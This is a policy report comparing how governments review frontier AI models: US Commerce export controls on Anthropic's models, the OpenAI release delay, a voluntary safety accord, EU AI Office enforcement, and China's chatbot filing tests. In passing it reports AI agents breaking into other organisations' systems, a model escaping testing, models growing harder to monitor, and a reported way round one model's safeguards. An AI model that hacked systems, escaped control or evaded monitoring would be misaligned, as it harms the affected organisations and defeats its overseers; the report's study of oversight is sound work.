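On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise not require one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its new Mythos and Fable models. The company could not reliably tell American customers from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the export restriction did not cover.

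The decision formally belonged to Commerce, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick himself.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter as they would an export licence application, and said the law did not require it. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler said the letter rested on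 "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

In other accounts, CAISI played a smaller part. According to Transformer, Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline, but these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says another private company had warned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic claimed that officials had worked with it on testing and assured it that the model was safe. Cato says the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no expert report.

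These accounts may all be true. CAISI could have produced an assessment, as Kessler implied, even if it was not the reason for the letter. Kessler had an interest in making the decision look technical and Anthropic in making it look arbitrary, while Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources. A dated report from CAISI would settle the matter, but the administration has not released one.

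Commerce reversed the decision in two stages. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick wrote again in late June to let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Both times he referred to "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product reaches someone who should not have it. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news) describes concern in Washington about misuse by military intelligence in China or Russia.

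The changes in those 18 days were partly technical, partly about conduct and partly political. According to the Cato Institute, Fable came back with new safeguards that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. DW describes a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Bessent and Wiles had also been pressing Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. CAISI may have mattered more at this stage, because Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the first letter, but nobody has published the results.

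Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It argued that the power should come from a statute, with a process "grounded in technical facts", and that this decision did not meet that standard.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The company had already shown officials its plans for the model and what it could do, and it gave the government the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the fullest account of these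 events.

Much less is known about this decision than about the export controls. OpenAI attributed the request to "the U.S. government" and named no official. Nobody has published a finding about the model to explain either the delay or its end. Transformer says CAISI was only peripherally involved in both. The 12 days between the limited launch and the clearance would have been enough for what AISI calls a standard test, so the government had time for a real examination, but it is unknown whether it carried one out or whether the result affected the date.

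In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but it declined to publish the text. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Transformer had reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the new arrangements, but without the text outsiders can't check whether it does. Companies outside the discussions also can't find out what the government will expect of them. The framework may already have been in use in September, when the White House reportedly asked to see new models before Britain's testers did.

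### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system in which the administration sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. The Center accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the controls on Anthropic turned every later request into a threat, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only.

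This is mostly right, but the two cases differ. The letter to Anthropic literally imposed a licence, because it made access for foreigners illegal without the government's permission. OpenAI broke no rule by planning a wide release and could in principle have refused, but a competitor had lost two products overnight two weeks earlier. Kessler made this connection himself in July. Asked by a congressman what would make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

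The system also resembles model approval much more than developer licensing. Officials were deciding about particular models, and nothing suggests that anyone inspected Anthropic's management, finances or internal security. Anthropic did make commitments about its behaviour as a company to get the controls lifted, but these were negotiated privately, and other developers may not know whether the same promises would be enough for them.

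The Cato Institute, at the opposite end of politics, reaches a similar conclusion. It also dislikes formal approval, and says an AI regulator modelled on the medicines regulator would be prone to capture and political pressure. But it thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because a statutory regulator must give public reasons tied to specific risks and allow an appeal. Without those duties, an administration could use the same powers to punish a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that, before an election, secretly accepts one political party as a trusted partner and rejects the other.

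There is some evidence of favouritism, but not enough to prove it. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court and had dismissed CAISI's director over his connection with the company. It then gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. But Anthropic's models were already on sale when the letter arrived, whereas OpenAI had briefed officials before its launch, and that alone could explain the different treatment. The controls also ended within three weeks, which is some evidence against a vendetta. A published standard would have let people compare the two cases.

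The administration's case for its action is that the risk was urgent. If a model can carry out serious cyberattacks and people have found a way round its safeguards, foreign intelligence services could be using it within hours. A new regulation takes months, but an is-informed letter takes effect at once. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

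Urgency justifies the letter of 12 June better than it justifies what followed, because an office that has to act quickly can still publish its reasons a few weeks later, with the sensitive parts removed. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone.

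### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems that summer, the administration turned its attention from models to the companies building them. On 29 September, Trump and six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking "in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

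The accord had no public timetable until the companies met officials on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House then announced:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models; announce a process for internal controls |
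| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

These commitments cover some of what a developer licence would examine, such as management and safety practices. But the companies will hire the auditors and write the internal standards. In November the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing was supposed to play if companies checked themselves or hired others to do it.

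That may be up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president, JD Vance, and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can only make recommendations. Its report is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

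The task force's leaders have said publicly that self-policing will not be enough. Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. In an October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the task force was looking at how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself. Such checks would take many more examiners than CAISI has. Kupor's agency, which oversees federal hiring, could help recruit them, and Trump had already told it in June to recruit more cybersecurity specialists.

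No one from CAISI is among the four leaders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. National security agencies know a great deal about foreign threats but have much less practice giving reasons that a refused applicant could challenge.

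### Knowledge, authority or independence

A lack of knowledge probably did not decide the events of June. CAISI had respected staff, agreements with both companies and, it seems, recent test results for at least one of the models. It is too small to examine every frontier model thoroughly, and its unpublished tests may have been poor. But nobody was obliged to use them, so better tests might well not have changed the outcome.

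The government as a whole also had authority, and with one letter it took two of the world's most capable models offline within a day. The people who held that authority did not do the testing. This is not necessarily a fault, since a minister can properly decide on the basis of a laboratory's findings. But no rule required Lutnick or the White House to obtain CAISI's findings, answer them or explain a decision that went against them.

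Moving the decision to CAISI, as some would like, would not solve this by itself. A president who can remove its director after four days and stop its reports could also get the decision he wanted from it. Independence therefore looks like the weakest of the three. More money would help CAISI test more models, but it would not protect an unwelcome result from the president.

Britain's AISI also answers to politicians, yet it publishes unwelcome findings. Its independence depends largely on ministers' willingness to leave it alone. AISI has never had to stop a product worth billions of dollars, and ministers might be less patient if it did. An American centre whose findings could stop such a product would need firmer protection, such as a fixed term for its director and a legal duty to publish at least a summary of its findings.

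## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike AISI and CAISI, which depend on those companies' voluntary cooperation, it has the legal power to demand documents and access to a model, order a company to change or withdraw the model, and fine the company.

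A company can start selling a new model in Europe without a licence from the AI Office, which supervises it from then on. European law is stricter about many medical devices, which private "notified bodies" have to certify before sale. The Office's task is easier than a licensing office's in one respect, because it never has to vouch for a developer and only has to show that a developer has broken a duty.

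### What the Office must judge

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have two extra years, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from hackers and report serious incidents. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

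The Office therefore has to know which models carry systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model carries it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that falls below 10^25. Counting operations takes little expertise, apart from the awkward cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Handling the exceptions takes much more, because someone has to notice that a small model is unusually capable and then prove it.

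Judging a company's plan for managing these risks is harder. Under a voluntary code of practice, the developer writes a safety and security framework that sets out in advance the levels of danger at which the company would add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer largely chooses those levels and has to justify them. Officials at the Office have to judge whether the levels are too lax, rather than just check the framework against a list, and scientists do not agree on where the levels should be.

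The Office must also be able to read developers' evidence critically to tell whether a company tested its model properly, and a licensing office would need the same skill.

These duties cover much of what a developer licence would examine, including technical competence, safety practice, security and, through the incident reports, openness. They do not cover the company's finances.

### From a request to a fine

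The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission gained that day: to request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or take the model off the European market.

Suppose Harrow, the careful firm with the dangerous chemistry model, sells that model in Europe, and a software company that builds on it finds that the model's safeguards fail easily. The software company can complain to the Office through a channel for such businesses. An engineer at Harrow could report the problem anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. A member of the public has no such route, because the general complaints form excludes the duties of model developers, as Help Net Security's *How to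 report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains.

The Office would begin by asking Harrow for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If Harrow's answers were not enough, the Office could evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and Harrow would have to provide access.

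If the evaluation gave the Commission serious and well-founded grounds to suspect a systemic risk, the Commission could require more safeguards or order Harrow to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It could also fine Harrow for breaking its duties, refusing information or access, or ignoring an order. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. Harrow could reply to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine and challenge the decision afterwards in the EU's Court of Justice.

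No case has gone this far, so nobody knows how long one would take. The American Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline within a day, and the European route would almost certainly be slower. But the Commission would have to state its reasons and let the company answer them, which the Commerce Department did not do in its letter.

### The staff

The Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Thirty-four worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A later AFP report, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (The New Indian Express), puts the whole Office at about 125 staff and does not explain the difference. Other counts of the safety team range from 36 to about 40. AISI, which has no power to compel anyone,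 has more than 100 technical staff.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It has also advertised contract jobs in both teams, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 additional positions during 2027. These figures do not show how many existing posts are vacant or their pay grades. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish business report, attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match salaries at AI companies.

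The best account of the safety team's staff comes from Politico, as summarised by the Croatian news site tportal in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing the code of practice. In January 2026 the Commission gave the job to Matthieu Delescluse, a career official who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the AI safety work, came from Google in Zurich. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has already left.

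The Commission does not name its junior officials, so outsiders can't judge the whole team's skill from three people. The head's lack of a technical background isn't necessarily a weakness, since running investigations under EU law is a job for an experienced official. Schellaert's departure is more worrying, because few people have his experience and a team of 38 would feel the loss. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, says the Commission needs to offer competitive pay and secure contracts to attract such people.

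Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that wants strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. If the safety team divided its time among ten developers, about four people would review each one's framework, tests, security and incidents. Four people are enough to read a company's reports critically, but probably too few to repeat many of the tests.

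### Expertise from outside

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and including Yoshua Bengio, advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" that a model poses a systemic risk. The panel cannot compel companies to act, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to punish anyone, but the alert system gives outside scientists a formal way to challenge the Office if it has overlooked a danger. The American order of June 2026 did not give anyone that role. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, partly to help with model testing.

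Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf in a particular case. They would be using the Commission's right of access, so a company that shut them out would risk a fine. They could report their findings, but the Commission would still make the decision. There is no public sign that it has appointed any such experts yet. It is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a September report by the German technology site Heise. That suggests it could not yet test the most advanced models by itself when its powers began.

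The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is the nearest thing Europe has to a written standard for judging frontier developers. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the Office its safety framework and a report on each new model, with the test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

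The Act can compel Meta even though the code cannot. A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must find another way to show that it meets them. When a company signs, the Office can compare its specific promises with what it did.

The weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the company. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Without that capacity, a reviewer can catch an inconsistent report but could miss one that is false but consistent.

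### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its new powers, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, so he may have seen the requests arrive.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Noticing that a company has not published a document takes little technical skill, so the second set provides less evidence about the Office's expertise.

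The Office faced a harder test when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* cites a Euronews report that the Commission had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

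Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. More staff might have helped the Office assemble the reports it had, but they could not have found incidents that the developers had missed unless the Office had its own access to the developers' records.

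It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Office would not apply the rules to testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Several legal experts disagree, and four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that the law leaves Europeans unprotected from dangerous experiments. The Commission's reading seems sensible as policy, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. The courts would have to decide whether that reading is legally correct, and a company facing a fine would have strong reason to challenge it.

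Access to models has been a problem too. The American government had restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Office's new right of access might help, but a developer could not obey both a European demand for access and a conflicting American export order.

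By early December the Office had announced no fines, market restrictions or findings against developers under these rules. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so this is weak evidence about whether the Office could complete one. So far it has shown that it can ask relevant questions and get companies to answer them, but it has not publicly shown that it can find a flaw in the answers.

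### Whether the Office is too small

Benifei told AFP that the Office had nowhere near enough staff for the risks, and asked the Commission to guarantee the Office "political backing, operational independence, resources, and technical staff". Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

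The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the rules were "fully fit for purpose" and had already made AI companies hand over information, though he gave no details. This defends the law more than the Office, which could still have too few people to enforce it. The Commission seems to accept that the Office needs more staff, since it asked for the 38 extra posts so that it could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks".

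The critics are probably right about technical staff. AISI's experience suggests that testing one model thoroughly can take specialists weeks, and the European team also has to review frameworks and build cases. But the political backing Benifei requested may matter just as much. The Office belongs to the Commission, which also has to deal with Washington over trade. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Commissioners considering a fine against an American AI developer would have that threat in mind, even if their engineers had strong evidence.

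## Approval before release in China and India

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public usually has to let the government examine it first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, has accepted more than a thousand generative AI services this way since 2023. India announced a permission requirement in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later. The Chinese system is probably the best evidence on whether a state can approve AI services in large numbers, although its examiners look mainly for forbidden political content and harm to consumers.

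### Who has to file

In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm. That phrase is vague, but in practice it covers all the usual public chatbots and image generators.

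Article 17 requires a filing but does not mention permission. The filing duty comes from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, officials added a second, much stricter procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through this procedure in 2024. One of them said that practice had started first and that formal law might follow. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a law-firm guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), still describes two filings, one for the algorithm with the national CAC and one for the generative AI service with its provincial office.

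Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan says regulators turned registration into something more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits better under the distinction that Guha and colleagues draw, because officials test the service and can keep it off the market. The scheme is a form of model approval, since officials approve a particular service and nobody licenses the developer.

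### From the form to the filing number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou from the city's Industry and Information Technology Bureau, gives the clearest official account of the procedure. A company first notifies the provincial cyberspace office and collects a form. It then assesses its own service and assembles a file, which includes the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The file also describes the training data and how the algorithm works.

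The provincial office also receives test accounts, some with the company's additional content filters on and some with them off. An examiner can therefore tell whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a filter catches it. These accounts reveal less than the "helpful only" versions that Britain's AISI asks for, because the model can still refuse requests.

Provincial officials read the file and test the service. If they are dissatisfied, they tell the company what to change, and it revises its documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once satisfied, they send the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails at this stage has to start again. A service that only calls a model already on file goes through a shorter "registration" with the local office and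 needs no security assessment report.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide gives officials a deadline. The lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to retrain its model several times before the CAC is satisfied, and that an applicant can't really fail, because one that is turned down adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may spend a long time doing this. The CAC publishes the successes but not the failures, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate or a typical waiting time.

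After launch, officials can inspect a service, order corrections and suspend it. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

### The test questions and pass marks

Since 1 November 2025 the main written standard has been GB/T 45654-2025, which replaced a technical document of February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published a translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally only a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports filing, registration and testing. It includes these checks:

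| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
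| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The third check stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover sensitive but permitted subjects, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs. The company has to build the question banks itself and update them at least monthly. It could write easy questions, but officials can use the test accounts to ask their own.

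Press reports from 2024 describe larger question banks. A Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard's figures are minimums, so a company may have to prepare far more questions than it specifies.

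These criteria are fairly simple to apply. An assessor needs a list of prohibited content, a sample of answers and people who can recognise a violation. Software can do much of the sorting. Companies can also prepare for such a predictable test, and Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help them pass.

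### Politics, consumers and dangerous capabilities

The first group of listed risks includes subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation or loss of privacy, and answers too inaccurate or useless for sensitive work such as medical advice. The main question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14. Political content therefore gets a great deal of attention, but the list also includes consumer protections that a regulator anywhere might want, such as checks on whether a chatbot leaks personal information or gives bad medical advice.

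The list of 31 risks doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. An examiner could count bomb-making instructions under terrorism, or under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But the standard doesn't require a chemist to write the questions, or anyone to try to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, so Harrow's dangerous chemistry model might well pass.

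The pass marks would also be poorly suited to such dangers. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank covered one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and answered everything else properly would score 97.5%, above the 90% required. An average makes sense for rude or inaccurate answers, which each do limited damage, but a single useful answer about nerve agents may be enough to cause a disaster.

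Parts of the standard cover the developer's own practices. Assessors look for records that the company trains and examines its data labellers, checks models for hidden backdoors, and separates the computers used for training from those that serve customers. They also interview the person responsible for intellectual property. These checks are closer to inspecting an organisation than anything AISI does, but they mostly concern data and content. The standard doesn't require assessors to check who can halt a dangerous training run or whether the company is short of money. Because the Interim Measures exempt development, a company can also keep a powerful model on its own servers without filing it.

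A filing number therefore means that officials accepted a service's documents and judged its sampled answers good enough. Officials have not necessarily found that the model is safe in AISI's sense or that its developer is responsible.

### The examiners

Little is publicly known about who does the testing. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not establish which. Accounts conflicted over whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only passed the papers on, and practice may have differed between provinces. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* described officials testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping.

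About 40 organisations drafted the standard, including the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several leading universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. The government could draw on engineers it didn't employ, but some of them worked for firms that would have to pass the test. The state has other technical bodies. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a safety benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts from an academy under the industry ministry, covering topics including cultural bias and privacy. It is unclear whether filing officials use it.

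In 2024 one lawyer said that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews for high-risk models only. The CAC has processed far more filings since then. The earlier totals below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest comes from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

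| Date | Services on file | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The monthly average rose from about 37 new filings in 2025 to about 66 in September and October 2026. These are counts of services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) warns that they do not equal the number of models or companies. The counts also don't show how carefully regulators reviewed each filing. A faster pace could result from more staff, better software, better-prepared applicants or a lighter review.

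The autumn notice also lists changed details for only one existing filing in two months. Under the standard, companies are supposed to reassess a model themselves after an important update, so the CAC seems to let developers handle most of the frequent updates.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Most recent changes extend the same approach. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, lists new rules that make services label AI-generated content from September 2025 and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that calls for AI risk monitoring and assessment. Guidance asks providers to immediately report serious incidents, such as large data leaks or grave breaches of "core socialist values". Enforcement has concentrated on content and services that never filed. In Shanghai, platforms working under the local cyberspace office had removed more than 2,700 AI agents by June 2025.

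In August 2025, China's industry ministry and other departments published draft ethics rules that would extend oversight further into development. Outside experts would review certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. These reviews would require judgement that a question bank can't provide.

In July 2026 the CAC also proposed a full revision of China's rules on internet services, which would give officials more power over companies themselves. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that providers would need approval from the telecommunications regulator, and that the government could restrict or ban serious offenders from the industry. A legal scholar interviewed there said this blacklist would catch firms that break the rules and then reopen under a new name. As with a developer licence, a firm could lose the right to operate because of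 its past conduct, but the offences mostly concern online platforms. Comments closed on 2 August, and the government had not announced that it had adopted the revision when UDN's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管* described it later that month.

### India's two weeks

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent its advisory to online platforms on 1 March 2024. Platforms were to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. They also had to ensure their AI did not produce unlawful content, discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, and to report back within 15 days. A general election was weeks away, and ministers had just criticised Google's Gemini for its answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

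The advisory did not specify which office would decide or what test a model would have to pass. It also did not define "unreliable", a word that fits every language model to some degree. Entrepreneurs and investors objected that start-ups would have to wait for officials while foreign competitors moved ahead. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could require permission when the underlying information technology law did not. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups were exempt, although the text contained no such exemption. He presented permission and labelling as a kind of insurance for companies against lawsuits from customers.

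On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the labels. It gave no detailed public explanation, but the objections are the most likely reason. Indian officials never had to examine an application, so the episode provides little evidence about how skilled they are.

China had an office to receive applications, a written list of what was forbidden and a passing score, all of which the Indian advisory lacked. With these in place, a state can evidently approve hundreds of models a year. China could do so because officials had chosen criteria that an ordinary assessor can check from a sample of answers. The CAC's record is not evidence that it, or any other office, could judge whether a model can help with a weapon or whether a company would report that its model can.

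## Licensing nuclear operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, judges the company that will run a plant as well as the plant. Its system is the closest of the older licensing systems to a developer licence for AI. In the 1980s the NRC had to decide in two long public proceedings whether a power company was honest enough to operate a reactor, and its written reasons show what evidence such a decision requires.

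### Competence and character

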